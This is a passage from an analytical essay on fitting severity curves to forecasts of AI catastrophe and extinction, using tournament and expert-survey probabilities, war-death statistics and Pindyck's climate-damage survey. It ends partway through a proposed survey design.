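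Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions hides a small difference in skill. Tournament participants answer the same questions. On otherwise identical assumptions, telling F and G apart would then take only about 100,000 questions under the logarithmic rule, or a little over a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, which a research programme could manage. The argument still holds for much smaller probabilities, since detecting a forecaster who never goes below one in a million would take more than ten million questions about events rarer than that. Atanasov's approach avoids the problem by comparing answers with known frequencies, but it assumes that skill at estimating the risks of lightning and falling fridges carries over to AI.

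The critics also think the numbers are probably too high. They argue that people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting, and that cautious forecasters choose the high end of their range because the logarithmic rule's penalty for a forecast of zero is unlimited if the event happens. The worry about selection is fair, but the point about scoring is weaker, because nobody paid the tournament's participants according to whether humanity goes extinct. Forecasters also get the best expected score under this rule by reporting the average of their range, which is what an economic model requires. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should report 0.505%, and a planner who maximises expected welfare should use that figure.

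The chance that one's own reasoning is wrong is another reason to distrust extremely small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's view that when the assessed risk is low, the chance of error in the assessment often dominates, and they conclude that forecasts which allow for such error must be guesses. But even a guess can rule out some numbers. A sceptic who gives a 1% chance that the tournament's AI experts are right about their 3% must accept a risk of at least 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. That is about 9,000 times the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million, which can be right only if there is almost no chance that the worried side is right.

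Narayanan and Kapoor add that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, it is those of the forecasting experts, because specialists have usually done worse. On the tournament's resolved questions, however, the two groups did equally well overall and the specialists did better on AI, so there is no support for ranking the forecasting experts higher in this case.

They end by considering how a government would use the numbers. Multiplying a 1% probability by billions of lives would justify almost any measure, including a halt to AI development, and they consider it reckless to act on that product when the 1% has no foundation. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risks and do good even if the risk is negligible.

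One reader replied that the critics' own claim, that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, is also a judgement about probabilities nobody can estimate, and that policies ought to be sound whether the risk is high or negligible. Karger's defence is that people in hearings and policy debates already assume a risk large enough to matter, and that an assumption is easier to dispute once someone has written it down. He compares this with the regular surveys of inflation forecasts that central banks follow.

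Forecasting research also provides evidence against the proposal to drop numbers altogether. In work described by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Barbara Mellers, Jeffrey Friedman and their co-authors found that replacing numerical forecasts with verbal phrases or a few broad categories made them less accurate. The loss of accuracy was especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. But the forecasts were about events that do sometimes happen, so the finding is better evidence for stating small probabilities precisely than for trusting any particular small probability about AI.

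Another reader's objection, which is harder to answer, is that AI risk has no baseline without protective effort. One can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, but AI companies work on making their systems reliable and controllable as part of making products that sell. A forecast of extinction by AI therefore already includes some unstated amount of protective effort, and anyone who models how much more to spend using that forecast has to guess the amount.

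The critique gives a modeller good reason to distrust any single probability at the extinction point and to report results over a range. It does not justify leaving the point out, which would amount to setting that probability to zero.

### An error at each end of the curve

How wide the range must be depends on how much an error in a forecast affects the curve. The slope depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so an extinction forecast five times too high has the same effect on it as a catastrophe forecast five times too low, but the height depends only on the catastrophe forecast. The table applies errors of a factor of five to the superforecasters' forecasts for 2100. A factor of six would make extinction more likely than catastrophe in two of the four cases, which is impossible.

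| Forecasts used | Expected share killed, curve on share killed | Expected share killed, curve on survivor ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original: catastrophe 2.13%, extinction 0.38% | 0.88% | 1.93% |
| Extinction five times lower | 0.52% | 1.77% |
| Extinction five times higher | 1.99% | 2.11% |
| Catastrophe five times lower | 0.40% | 0.42% |
| Catastrophe five times higher | 2.60% | 8.85% |

On either scale, the expected share killed depends more on the catastrophe forecast than on the extinction forecast. For small errors, a 10% change in the catastrophe forecast moves the expected share by about 6% on the share curve and 9% on the survivor-ratio curve, while a 10% change in the extinction forecast moves it by about 4% and 0.5%. The exception is a model in which only extinction counts, such as Jones's, because any error in the extinction forecast then carries through in full to the result.

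If the catastrophe forecast is sound, even an enormous overstatement of extinction risk has a limited effect on the expected share of humanity killed. Suppose the true probability of extinction were 600,000 times lower than the superforecasters' median, which is the full factor by which question format changed the public's estimates, while the probability of catastrophe stayed at 2.13%. The expected share killed would fall from 0.88% to 0.25% on the share curve and from 1.93% to 1.15% on the survivor-ratio curve. No curve could put it below 0.21%, because every catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity.

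If the format inflated both forecasts by the same factor, correcting for it would lower the whole curve without changing its slope. With a 600,000-fold correction, expected deaths on the share curve would fall from 70 million to fewer than 120. The public lowered its estimates of both catastrophe and extinction when the format changed, so researchers who test new formats on experts and superforecasters should include the catastrophe question, even though people seem able to give answers like 2% or 12% in percentages.

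## The shape of the tail

Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction fix only two points on a severity curve. The probability of catastrophe sets the curve's height at the death of 10% of humanity, and the probability of extinction then determines one more parameter, such as the tail index of a Pareto curve. If the curve has another free parameter, infinitely many versions of it fit both forecasts. Choosing a Pareto curve therefore means assuming how probability falls between the two points.

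### Five shapes and what they assume

Under the Pareto curve, cut off at 100%, disasters grow in the same way at every size. A disaster that has killed 10% of humanity is as likely to reach 20% as one that has killed 40% is to reach 80%. Extinction happens when this growth continues until no one is left.

The generalised Pareto distribution relaxes this assumption. Above the 10% threshold, its exceedance curve is

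P(S ≥ s) = c × (1 + ξ(s − 0.1)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, sets how fat the tail is. When ξ is positive, the far tail behaves like a Pareto curve with index 1/ξ. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential curve, on which each further ten percentage points of humanity cut the probability by the same factor. When ξ is negative, the curve reaches zero at a finite size. Cirillo and Taleb use this family for wars because of a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan: for a large class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold follow the formula approximately. That is a reason to look inside the family, but not a reason to prefer any particular ξ. Cirillo and Taleb could estimate ξ from 331 conflicts above their threshold of 25,000 deaths, whereas for AI nobody has any events to use.

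On a lognormal curve, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. This shape suits a toll that is the product of many independent factors, such as the number of people a pathogen reaches, the share of them it infects and the share of those infected who die. Each doubling of the toll cuts the probability of exceeding it by a larger factor than the doubling before, so the tail thins faster than a Pareto tail. The curve has two parameters, its centre and its spread, and a modeller may add a third, the probability that AI kills anyone at all. If that probability is set to 100%, the superforecasters' two forecasts determine the centre and spread, and the curve then gives an even chance that AI kills at least 550,000 people by 2100.

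A loguniform curve gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so a toll between 10% and 20% is as likely as one between 20% and 40%. It represents the beliefs of someone who has no idea of the toll's order of magnitude. The curve needs an upper limit, which must be 165% of the population to match the superforecasters on the share scale, with everything above 100% counted as extinction. Grilo rejected a loguniform curve on the survivor ratio because it would make a loss of 90% to 99% of humanity as likely as a loss of 99.99% to 99.999%.

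The remaining shape gives extinction a term of its own:

P(S ≥ s) = (c − e) × G(s) + e

Here G(s) is the fraction of partial catastrophes that kill at least a share s of humanity. It falls from 1 at a 10% loss to 0 at 100%. The cut Pareto curve also ends with a point mass of 0.38% on extinction, but there the size of the mass determines how quickly the probability of partial losses falls with severity. A separate point mass assumes that extinction has its own causes and that the extinction forecast gives no information about G.

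### Many curves through the same two points

For any value of ξ, a generalised Pareto curve passes through both forecasts if

σ = 0.9ξ / ((c/e)^ξ − 1)

With the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, an exponential tail (ξ = 0) has a σ of 0.52 and gives a 0.99% chance that AI kills at least half of humanity by 2100. With ξ = 1, σ is 0.20 and the chance is 0.70%. The chance must lie between 0.38%, if every partial catastrophe kills less than half of humanity, and 2.13%, if every one kills at least half. Varying ξ can produce any value between these limits. The chance falls towards 0.38% as ξ increases and rises towards 2.13% as ξ becomes strongly negative.

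Both Pareto curves from the earlier fits are generalised Pareto curves. The curve fitted to the share killed has a ξ of 1.34. The curve fitted to the survivor ratio, rewritten in terms of the share killed, has a ξ of about −8.3 and reaches zero just beyond 100%. Choosing between the two scales therefore meant choosing ξ. Someone choosing a shape parameter directly would be very unlikely to pick −8.3, which is some reason to treat the survivor-ratio curve as an extreme case.

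The table fits all the shapes to the same two forecasts. In the point-mass row, the slope of the partial losses comes from the superforecasters' forecasts for nuclear war, which give an index of 1.73.

| Shape | Chance that at least half die | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any curve | 0.38% | 0.56% |
| Point mass, partial losses as for nuclear war | 0.46% | 0.72% |
| Pareto on share killed (ξ = 1.34) | 0.64% | 0.88% |
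| Lognormal | 0.66% | 0.90% |
| Generalised Pareto, ξ = 1 | 0.70% | 0.93% |
| Loguniform on share killed | 0.91% | 1.06% |
| Exponential (ξ = 0) | 0.99% | 1.13% |
| Pareto on survivor ratio (ξ ≈ −8.3) | 1.99% | 1.93% |
| Upper limit for any curve | 2.13% | 2.13% |

Except for the survivor-ratio curve, the fitted shapes give fairly similar expected deaths, from 58 million to 90 million in a population of 8 billion. Their estimates of how often AI kills at least half of humanity differ more, by a factor of two. The tail shape also affects the estimate from the AI experts' forecasts, which give a 6.5% chance of losing at least half of humanity with an exponential tail and 5.1% with ξ = 1.

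The lognormal and the share-scale Pareto curve make opposite predictions about the far tail, but they are almost indistinguishable between 10% and 100% because that range spans only one factor of ten. The choice between them hardly matters when there is already a forecast at each end, but it matters a great deal when extrapolating from thousands of deaths to billions.

### Whether the largest disasters follow the curve

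Owen Cotton-Barratt objected to Grilo's use of a power law. He worried that the results depended heavily on it, since it makes very large events rare by assumption. He argued that the largest events are often much bigger than a power law fitted to the others would predict, because they come from a different mechanism that leaves no trace among the smaller ones. He thought that nearly all of the risk of human extinction within a year comes from some powerful new technology, which could supply such a mechanism.

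Cotton-Barratt drew on the physicist Didier Sornette's theory of "dragon-kings". *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) gives examples from six systems and explains that "king" refers to the wealth of royal families, which lies far above the Pareto curve that fits everyone else in the country. *Dragon-kings* (2012) defines them as extreme events that belong to a different population from the rest, because they are subject to amplifying mechanisms that are not fully active for smaller events. The idea came from stock markets. According to *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024), extreme falls from peak to trough are 10 to 100 times more frequent than a curve fitted to 99% of the falls would predict.

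The evidence from other fields is weaker. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) lists weather, ruptures in materials and epileptic seizures among the phenomena with evidence for dragon-kings, but calls the evidence inconclusive in several cases, including earthquakes. Dragon-kings are rare, which makes them hard to tell apart from ordinary large events on a fat tail. *Black swans or dragon kings?* (2011) proposes a statistical test that compares recorded events with the fitted tail, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare.

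Grilo replied with two cases in which the tail thins out faster than a power law. One is solar storms. A 2012 study by Peter Riley put the chance of another storm as strong as the Carrington event of 1859 at 12% per decade. David Roodman reanalysed the record for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy's *geomagnetic storms using extreme value theory gauge risk* explains that Riley assumed a power law without testing it, and Coefficient Giving's *updating my risk estimate for the geomagnetic big one* reports that an exponential tail fits the data better. *Extreme geomagnetic storms* takes the better approach of fitting both a power law and a lognormal, then testing whether the record supports one over the other. But storm strength is a physical quantity that depends on the sun, so its tail has little bearing on how many people a disaster kills.

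Wars are the more relevant case. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo fits Pareto curves to estimates of the share of humanity that conflicts killed each year from 1400 to 2000, using smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years. The curve for the deadliest half or so of the years gives an annual extinction risk of roughly 0.012%. The curve for the deadliest 32 years gives about one in 110 billion, more than ten million times lower. Grilo puts the most weight on the deadliest years because they are closest to extinction.

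The deadliest years are weak evidence, however, because after Grilo's corrections most of them seem to come from a single war. The Conflict Catalog misses most early conflicts, so Grilo scales its figures up by guessed factors, including a factor of about twelve for the first half of the 17th century. This puts the highest values in the Thirty Years' War, which lasted 31 calendar years. Historians are very unlikely to have missed nine-tenths of the deaths in such a well-known war, so the correction probably exaggerates its death toll. Without the correction, the peaks fall in the two world wars. In Grilo's percentiles, the curve also falls quite gently over most of its range, with a tail index of about 0.5 for years in which conflict killed between 0.01% and 0.1% of humanity, and about 0.8 from there to 0.6%. It falls steeply only in the last thirty or so points.

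Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, notes that estimates are least reliable for the largest wars because there are so few of them. In response to an earlier analysis, he also told Grilo that even when a power law generates the data, the last few points often appear to bend downwards by chance. Grilo's results also show how little the record constrains the estimated probability of extinction. Across the 111 types of distribution he fitted to the same data, the median annual probability was zero, but the 95th percentile was 5%. He rightly dismisses the 5%, since it would have given humanity almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000.

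Grilo's better argument is that a power law must fail somewhere, because no disaster can kill 80 billion people. But this limit on deaths does not show how the power law fails. The tail may bend down well before the limit because disasters lose force as they grow, or disasters may keep their force until nobody is left. We can choose between these possibilities only with a view about the mechanisms involved.

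Grilo cannot rule out flatter or steeper stretches of the tail, so he keeps the Pareto curve as a compromise. That is reasonable for conflicts, where the aim is to estimate an unknown extinction risk by extending a curve. A modeller who calibrates to AI forecasts already has an estimate of extinction risk, so a dragon-king cannot make the curve understate it. Instead, if extinction has its own mechanism, a single curve through both forecasts will make partial catastrophes too severe, because it has to stay high enough to reach 0.38% at the end. In the table above, giving extinction a separate term lowers the chance of losing at least half of humanity from 0.64% to 0.46%.

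### War deaths and the figure of 1.6

Grilo has also used a tail index of about 1.6 for war deaths, the average from a review of earlier fits. Figures near 1.6 appear throughout the research on wars, but they are not tail indices. Treating 1.6 as one would mean that a war ten times as large is 40 times as rare. It would also make AI disasters look much more prone to extremes than wars, because the AI forecasts imply an index of only 0.60 to 0.75 on the share scale.

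Most of the exponents cited here are density exponents. A density curve gives the relative probability of a war of a particular size, while an exceedance curve gives the probability of a war of at least that size. For a power law, the density exponent is one more than the exceedance exponent, or tail index. Clauset fits a density exponent of 1.53 to the 51 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 with at least 7,061 battle deaths, so the tail index is 0.53. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) repeats the 1.53. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) finds similar exponents in three databases of conflicts, and in records of earthquakes, storms and wildfires. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives one range for whole wars and a much higher figure for the individual events within a war.

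Cirillo and Taleb also report numbers close to 1.6, but theirs are shape parameters, each the reciprocal of a tail index. The two conventions give similar numbers only because the tail index for wars happens to be close to 0.618, where adding 1 to the index and dividing 1 by it give the same result.

| Events | Published figure | Tail index |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 (Clauset) | 1.53, density exponent | 0.53 |
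| Conflicts in three databases (*Fat tailed distributions*) | 1.54 to 1.64, density exponent | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| Conflicts since AD 1 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 1.50 to 1.59, shape parameter | 0.63 to 0.67 |
| Whole wars (*Toward a Unified Understanding*) | 1.5 to 1.7, density exponent | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Events within one war (*Toward a Unified Understanding*) | about 2.5, density exponent | about 1.5 |
| Disasters of all kinds (*Fat tailed distributions*) | 1.48, density exponent | 0.48 |

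The correction reverses Grilo's conclusion, drawn from an index of 1.6, that preventing smaller wars averts more deaths in expectation than preventing larger ones. With an index of 0.6, a war ten times as large is only four times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size contributes two and a half times as many expected deaths as the step below. Grilo's data from 1400 to 2000 agree with the lower index. Conflict killed at least 0.1% of humanity in 22% of those years, and they account for 76% of the deaths, measured as a share of population.

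When all the figures use the same convention and are compared on the logarithm of the survivor ratio, the fairer scale here, the AI forecasts still imply a somewhat fatter tail than the historical data do. But the gap is much smaller than the one between 0.7 and 1.6.

### Whether history bears on AI

The best argument for using historical tails is that they have hardly changed over time. Clauset cannot distinguish the record of interstate wars from a model in which the sizes and timing of wars follow the same rules throughout, even though the period includes both cavalry charges and nuclear weapons. He calls this stability "a profound mystery". Storms and earthquakes have similar tail indices. A modeller with no other information could reasonably start with an index of 0.5 to 0.7 for any disaster that grows by spreading.

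Extending the war curve to the sizes that matter for AI tests whether its tail fits the forecasters' views. On Clauset's fit, about 54% of wars exceed 7,061 battle deaths, and a new war begins every 1.91 years on average. Extrapolating gives about a 6% chance per century of a war with at least 800 million battle deaths, roughly 10% of humanity, and a 1.7% chance of one with at least 8 billion. (The same method gives 37% for a war as deadly as the Second World War, fairly close to the 43% that Clauset obtains by simulation.) The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, close to the extrapolated figure for a 10% loss, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, less than a twentieth of the extrapolated figure. The comparison is inexact because the forecasts include civilian deaths and cover a shorter period. Still, the superforecasters, whose AI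 forecasts supply the calibration, evidently do not believe that war's historical tail continues to extinction, so it would be odd to impose that tail on their view of AI.

The extrapolation from Clauset's war data to the deaths of a tenth of humanity is very long. The largest war in the data, the Second World War, caused 16.6 million battle deaths, and a tenth of humanity is 48 times as many. Clauset found in earlier work with Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman that a lognormal fits about as well as a power law within the range of the data. The rules he treats as stable may also have changed. He calculates that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another hundred years before it was statistically distinguishable from luck, so the danger of war could already have changed without showing in the record.

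Another difficulty is that Clauset counts deaths, while a curve for AI describes the share of humanity killed. Converting deaths to shares of world population would be harmless if wars grew in proportion to population, but he finds little evidence that they do. The definition of an event matters even more. *Toward a Unified Understanding* shows by simulation that summing events whose sizes have a tail index of about 1.5 within each war produces whole wars with an index of about 0.5 to 0.7. The tournament counts all deaths within five years as one catastrophe. Two forecasters may hold the same view of the danger and still need different curves if one imagines a single AI-enabled attack and the other imagines a five-year campaign of them.

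The strongest objection to using historical tails is that an AI catastrophe may unfold through a different mechanism. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* points out that a war can become large in only three ways: it starts large, it lasts a long time, or the fighting intensifies. People can interrupt all three. As a war spreads, public pressure to end it grows, and alliances and supply lines become harder to manage. An AI system that had taken over would have no public to answer to, and it might be good at managing many fronts at once. But these limits would still apply to a war in which governments used AI to fight each other, and a pathogen designed with a language model's help would still spread as pathogens do. Historical tails are therefore relevant to AI disasters that work through war, disease or broken infrastructure, but not to those in which AI itself is the adversary.

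### When extinction needs its own term

A modeller can decide between a single severity curve and a separate point mass at extinction by asking whether the extinction forecast would fall if partial catastrophes became less likely. Suppose that better screening of DNA orders halved the chance that AI helps someone cause a pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity. If extinction would come from a more extreme pandemic of the same kind, its probability should fall roughly in proportion, and a single curve is right. If extinction would come from a takeover, screening would leave its probability almost unchanged, and the model needs a separate term for it.

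The superforecasters' forecasts look more like the second case. If the severity of all AI catastrophes followed the curve they expect for nuclear catastrophes, only 1.9% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the chance of extinction by AI would be 0.04%. Their median forecast is 0.38%, about ten times higher, so roughly nine-tenths of the extinction risk has to come from something outside the nuclear-like curve. The rise in the extinction share between 2030 and 2100 also suggests the second case, because a single Pareto curve can fit it only if every kind of AI disaster becomes deadlier at once.

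This evidence is suggestive at best. It depends on the assumption that AI disasters short of takeover resemble nuclear wars, and on ratios of medians, which the previous sections gave reasons to distrust. Someone who thinks takeover is improbable, and that AI mainly makes familiar weapons more effective, should prefer a single curve. So should someone who thinks a hostile AI's power could lie anywhere on a continuous range, from enough to kill a tenth of humanity to more than enough to kill everyone, because extinction would then be the upper end of one process.

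A drawback of the point mass is that the two forecasts then determine the probability of partial catastrophes (1.75% for the superforecasters) but not their size, so the modeller has to base the size distribution G on some other source. The expected share killed is 0.72% if G is based on the superforecasters' view of nuclear war, 0.91% if G has an index of 0.6, as for wars and epidemics, and 1.06% if G is loguniform. A modeller who has no view on G should report the limits of 0.56% and 2.13%.

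A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, either. If an AI killed everyone except a few remote communities, as some tournament teams thought likely, more than 5,000 people might survive, and the event would count as a partial catastrophe. A Pareto or loguniform G would then miss a second concentration of probability just below 100%. Each 0.1 percentage points of probability moved there from catastrophes that kill a fifth of humanity raises the expected share killed by 0.08 percentage points, or more than 6 million expected deaths.

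## Asking for more points on the curve

With forecasts at only two catastrophe sizes, a modeller has to guess how probability falls between and below them. The obvious remedy is to ask the same people about more sizes. An economist has done this for climate damage, and a large 2025 survey of AI experts came close.

### A ladder of losses from climate change

In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, Pindyck (2018) asked experts for the probabilities that climate change would make world GDP at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% lower by 2066 than it would otherwise be, if governments took no new steps to cut emissions. He added a sixth point by assuming that the loss could not be negative.

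Pindyck chose his experts by citations. He searched for recent publications on climate change, found about 50,000, and emailed 6,833 people who had written the most cited tenth in five research areas. About 1,000 replied. He discarded incomplete, nonsensical and extreme replies, which left 534, about twice as many from climate scientists as from economists.

He fitted curves to φ = −ln(1 − z), where z is the share of GDP lost. φ is the logarithm of the survivor ratio, with output in place of people. It has no upper limit, so he could compare thin-tailed and fat-tailed curves. He used the curves to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by each tonne of carbon dioxide. He calculated it as the present value of avoiding every loss of 20% or more, divided by the emission cuts needed to avoid those losses, so his estimate depends directly on the tail.

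The table gives his results for all 534 respondents. The chances of losing at least 50% and 90% are calculated here from the parameters he reports.

| Curve | Fit to the answers (R²) | Average loss | Loss of at least 20% | Loss of at least 50% | Loss of at least 90% | Social cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma (thin tail) | 0.37 | 13.9% | 26% | 3% | 0.003% | $209 |
| Lognormal | 0.38 | 15.9% | 26% | 8% | 1.3% | $278 |
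| Fréchet (fat tail) | 0.38 | 16.0% | 26% | 12% | 4.8% | $295 |

The three curves fit equally well, agree at a 20% loss and give similar average losses. At 50%, the largest loss Pindyck asked about, they differ fourfold. Each curve is a compromise among several hundred people who disagreed widely, and his fitting method gives small probabilities little weight. At 90%, the curves differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so asking about five loss sizes did little to determine the probabilities of larger losses.

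Asking each respondent for six points did not show Pindyck which family of curves was right. When he fitted each respondent separately, almost every curve had an R² above 0.90, so the fits could not distinguish a thin tail from a fat one. He also fitted a generalised Pareto curve to the pooled answers, but dropped it because its R² was only 0.19. Its estimated tail index was 38, which implies a very thin tail for a curve that is supposed to be fat-tailed.

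The choice of curve changed the social cost of carbon by a factor of 1.4 for the whole sample and 2.3 for the economists, whose answers implied $149 to $348. The choice of respondents mattered more. Answers from respondents who rated their confidence in their probabilities at 3 or more out of 5 implied $108 to $138, about half the whole sample's figures. These respondents expected about the same most likely loss as the others but usually gave extreme losses lower probabilities. Trimming outliers more strictly lowered this range to $67 to $86.

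The survey also shows what goes wrong when people fill in a ladder by themselves. Only about 9% of the people Pindyck contacted gave usable answers. Some gave higher probabilities for larger losses, which is impossible if every loss of 50% is also a loss of 20%. They probably thought each question covered a separate range of losses. If their answers summed to less than one, Pindyck added them up to recover the exceedance probabilities. Otherwise he dropped them. He also replaced answers of zero with small numbers, from 1% for a 2% loss down to one in a million for a 50% loss. This hardly affects a curve fitted to the probabilities themselves. But extinction forecasts differ by factors of thousands, so a modeller would want to fit their logarithms, and the number chosen to replace zero could then determine the tail.

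### One hundred points over five levels

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again. It ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

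The survey covered 24 AI risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years if companies and governments took no additional steps against AI risks. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

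| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
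| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

Each answer has the form of a severity distribution. Adding up the points from the top level downwards gives an exceedance probability at each threshold. Because the points must sum to 100, nobody can give the impossible answers that some of Pindyck's respondents gave. The risk with the most points on the catastrophic level was "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI abilities such as deception, weapons design and cyber-offence that could lead to mass harm. Experts gave it 21.5% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. When they assumed that companies and governments made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, the average fell to 12%.

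The 21.5% cannot calibrate the far tail, mainly because the top level is not subdivided. It runs from one million deaths, about 0.01% of humanity, to extinction, 8,000 times as many, so the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity could be anything from zero to 21.5%. Even if all 21.5% stood for deaths, a Pareto curve starting at one million would put that chance at 0.03% with a tail index of 1, 0.8% with an index of 0.5, and 5.6% with an index of 0.2.

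Not every point on the curve represents deaths, however. In its instructions, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm would reach. An expert who expected a cyberattack to cost $100 billion without killing anyone would therefore have put it on the same level as human extinction. The thresholds for deaths and financial loss also differ greatly in value. At Jones's $250,000 for a year of life, the years lost by a million Americans who each lose 40 are worth $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot testers found it too low, which left no level for a loss of $50 billion.

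The format may also raise the top figure. Someone with no opinion who spread the points evenly would put 20 on each level, close to the average for dangerous capabilities. Not everyone did this, since the panel's average rating for that risk was 3.49 out of 5 and an even spread would give 3. But a person who thinks a catastrophe has a chance of one in 10,000 can hardly express that with 100 points, and the published figure is a mean, which a few high answers can raise. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, about a seventieth of the 21.5%. Different definitions alone could explain most of that gap, so it does not show which panel is more pessimistic.

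A modeller cannot solve the problem by combining the 24 risks, because they overlap. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", the second of which experts gave a 21.0% chance of catastrophe. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance and the other six more than 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 89%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because they did not ask about the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

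### A third point below the catastrophe threshold

LEAP's question about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 provides a rough third point for the curve over deaths. Fifty deaths are about six billionths of a population of 8 billion, so the death of 10% of humanity is a loss 16 million times larger. The tail index between the two sizes is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, divided by the logarithm of 16 million.

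The first index in the table uses the probabilities directly. The second converts each probability p into an expected number of events, −ln(1 − p), because a probability cannot exceed 100% however many small disasters occur. This conversion assumes that events arrive independently.

| Forecasts for 2050 | Smaller event | Catastrophe | Index from probabilities | Index from expected events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
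| LEAP experts, slow progress | 62% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| LEAP experts, no scenario named | 62% | 2% | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 62% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Superforecasters, LEAP and tournament | 70% | 0.73% | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The tournament's forecasts for 2100 gave indices of 0.60 and 0.75 above the 10% threshold. For 2050, which is the fairer comparison, they gave 0.66 for the experts and 1.39 for the superforecasters. The curve is therefore much flatter for death tolls below a tenth of humanity than above it, and no single Pareto curve can fit all three points. If the experts' upper curve continued downwards, AI would be certain to kill at least 8 million people by 2050, yet the panel gives only a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Under the expected-events method, extending the 0.66 index down to 50 deaths would imply more than a thousand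 events of at least that size by 2050, nearly one a week.

Extending the lower curve upwards also fails, because it gives higher probabilities of extinction than the forecasters did. Starting from the tournament experts' 5% for catastrophe, an index of 0.15 gives a 3.5% chance of extinction by 2050, but those experts forecast 1.1%. A lognormal curve through 62% and 5% bends in the right direction but still gives 2.8%. For superforecasters, the lower Pareto curve gives 0.39% and the lognormal 0.22%, but they forecast 0.03%.

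The inputs come from different panels and years, and the lower threshold counts events with either at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Mixing deaths with money does not weaken the conclusion, because counting only deaths would lower the probability at that threshold and flatten the curve further. Inflated forecasts of catastrophe are a more serious worry, since people who answer in percentages may not go low enough. If LEAP's 2% were ten times too high, the index would rise from 0.21 to 0.35, and if it were a hundred times too high, to 0.48. An index of 0.48 would be near those for wars and epidemics, but still below the experts' 0.66.

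If the flat stretch is real, small and large disasters probably have different causes. Few infrastructure failures or cyberattacks, the most common smaller events in LEAP's forecasts, would grow to kill a tenth of humanity, and a takeover or an engineered pandemic might not produce smaller death tolls at all. A single curve joining the two groups would then describe neither group well. A modeller could use one curve for smaller events and another for catastrophes, or at least change the slope at the 10% threshold.

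The third point does little to limit the expected share killed. With an index of 0.21 and a 2% chance of catastrophe, smaller events add only 0.05 percentage points, or about 4 million deaths. Catastrophes that kill 45% of people on average, as on the experts' curve for 2050, would add 0.9 points. But the three forecasts also allow most of the smaller events to kill just under 10% of people, which would add as much as 6 points. Only questions about death tolls between 50 and 800 million can rule this out.

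### A question that would fill the gap

A better survey would ask the same people how likely each of several death tolls is, with the same cause and deadline for all of them. The thresholds could be one million deaths, 1% of humanity, 10%, 50%, 90% and fewer than 5,000 survivors. All of them should use the tournament's five-year window, and the 10% and 5,000 thresholds should stay the same so that the answers can be compared with those from 2022. Financial losses and lost rights should be covered in a separate question.

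The 50% step would be worth adding even if a researcher could add only one. With forecasts only at 10% and at extinction, the superforecasters' expected share of people killed by AI catastrophes can lie anywhere in a range 1.6 percentage points wide. Any answer at 50% would narrow that range by at least four-ninths. The 90% step is meant to distinguish the two Pareto curves fitted earlier, which differ fourfold at that size.

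After the first step, each question should be conditional. Respondents would give the probability that AI causes at least one million deaths, then the probability that the toll reaches 1% of humanity if it reaches one million, and so on for each higher step. Multiplying the answers gives the exceedance probability at each size. These probabilities cannot rise with severity, so Pindyck's impossible answers could not occur. Respondents would also rarely have to give very small probabilities. The table shows what the superforecasters would have answered above the 10% step if their beliefs followed either of the two curves fitted to their forecasts for 2100.

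| Question | Pareto curve on share killed | Pareto curve on survivor ratio |
|---|---|---|
| If AI kills at least 10%, does it kill at least 50%? | 30% | 93% |
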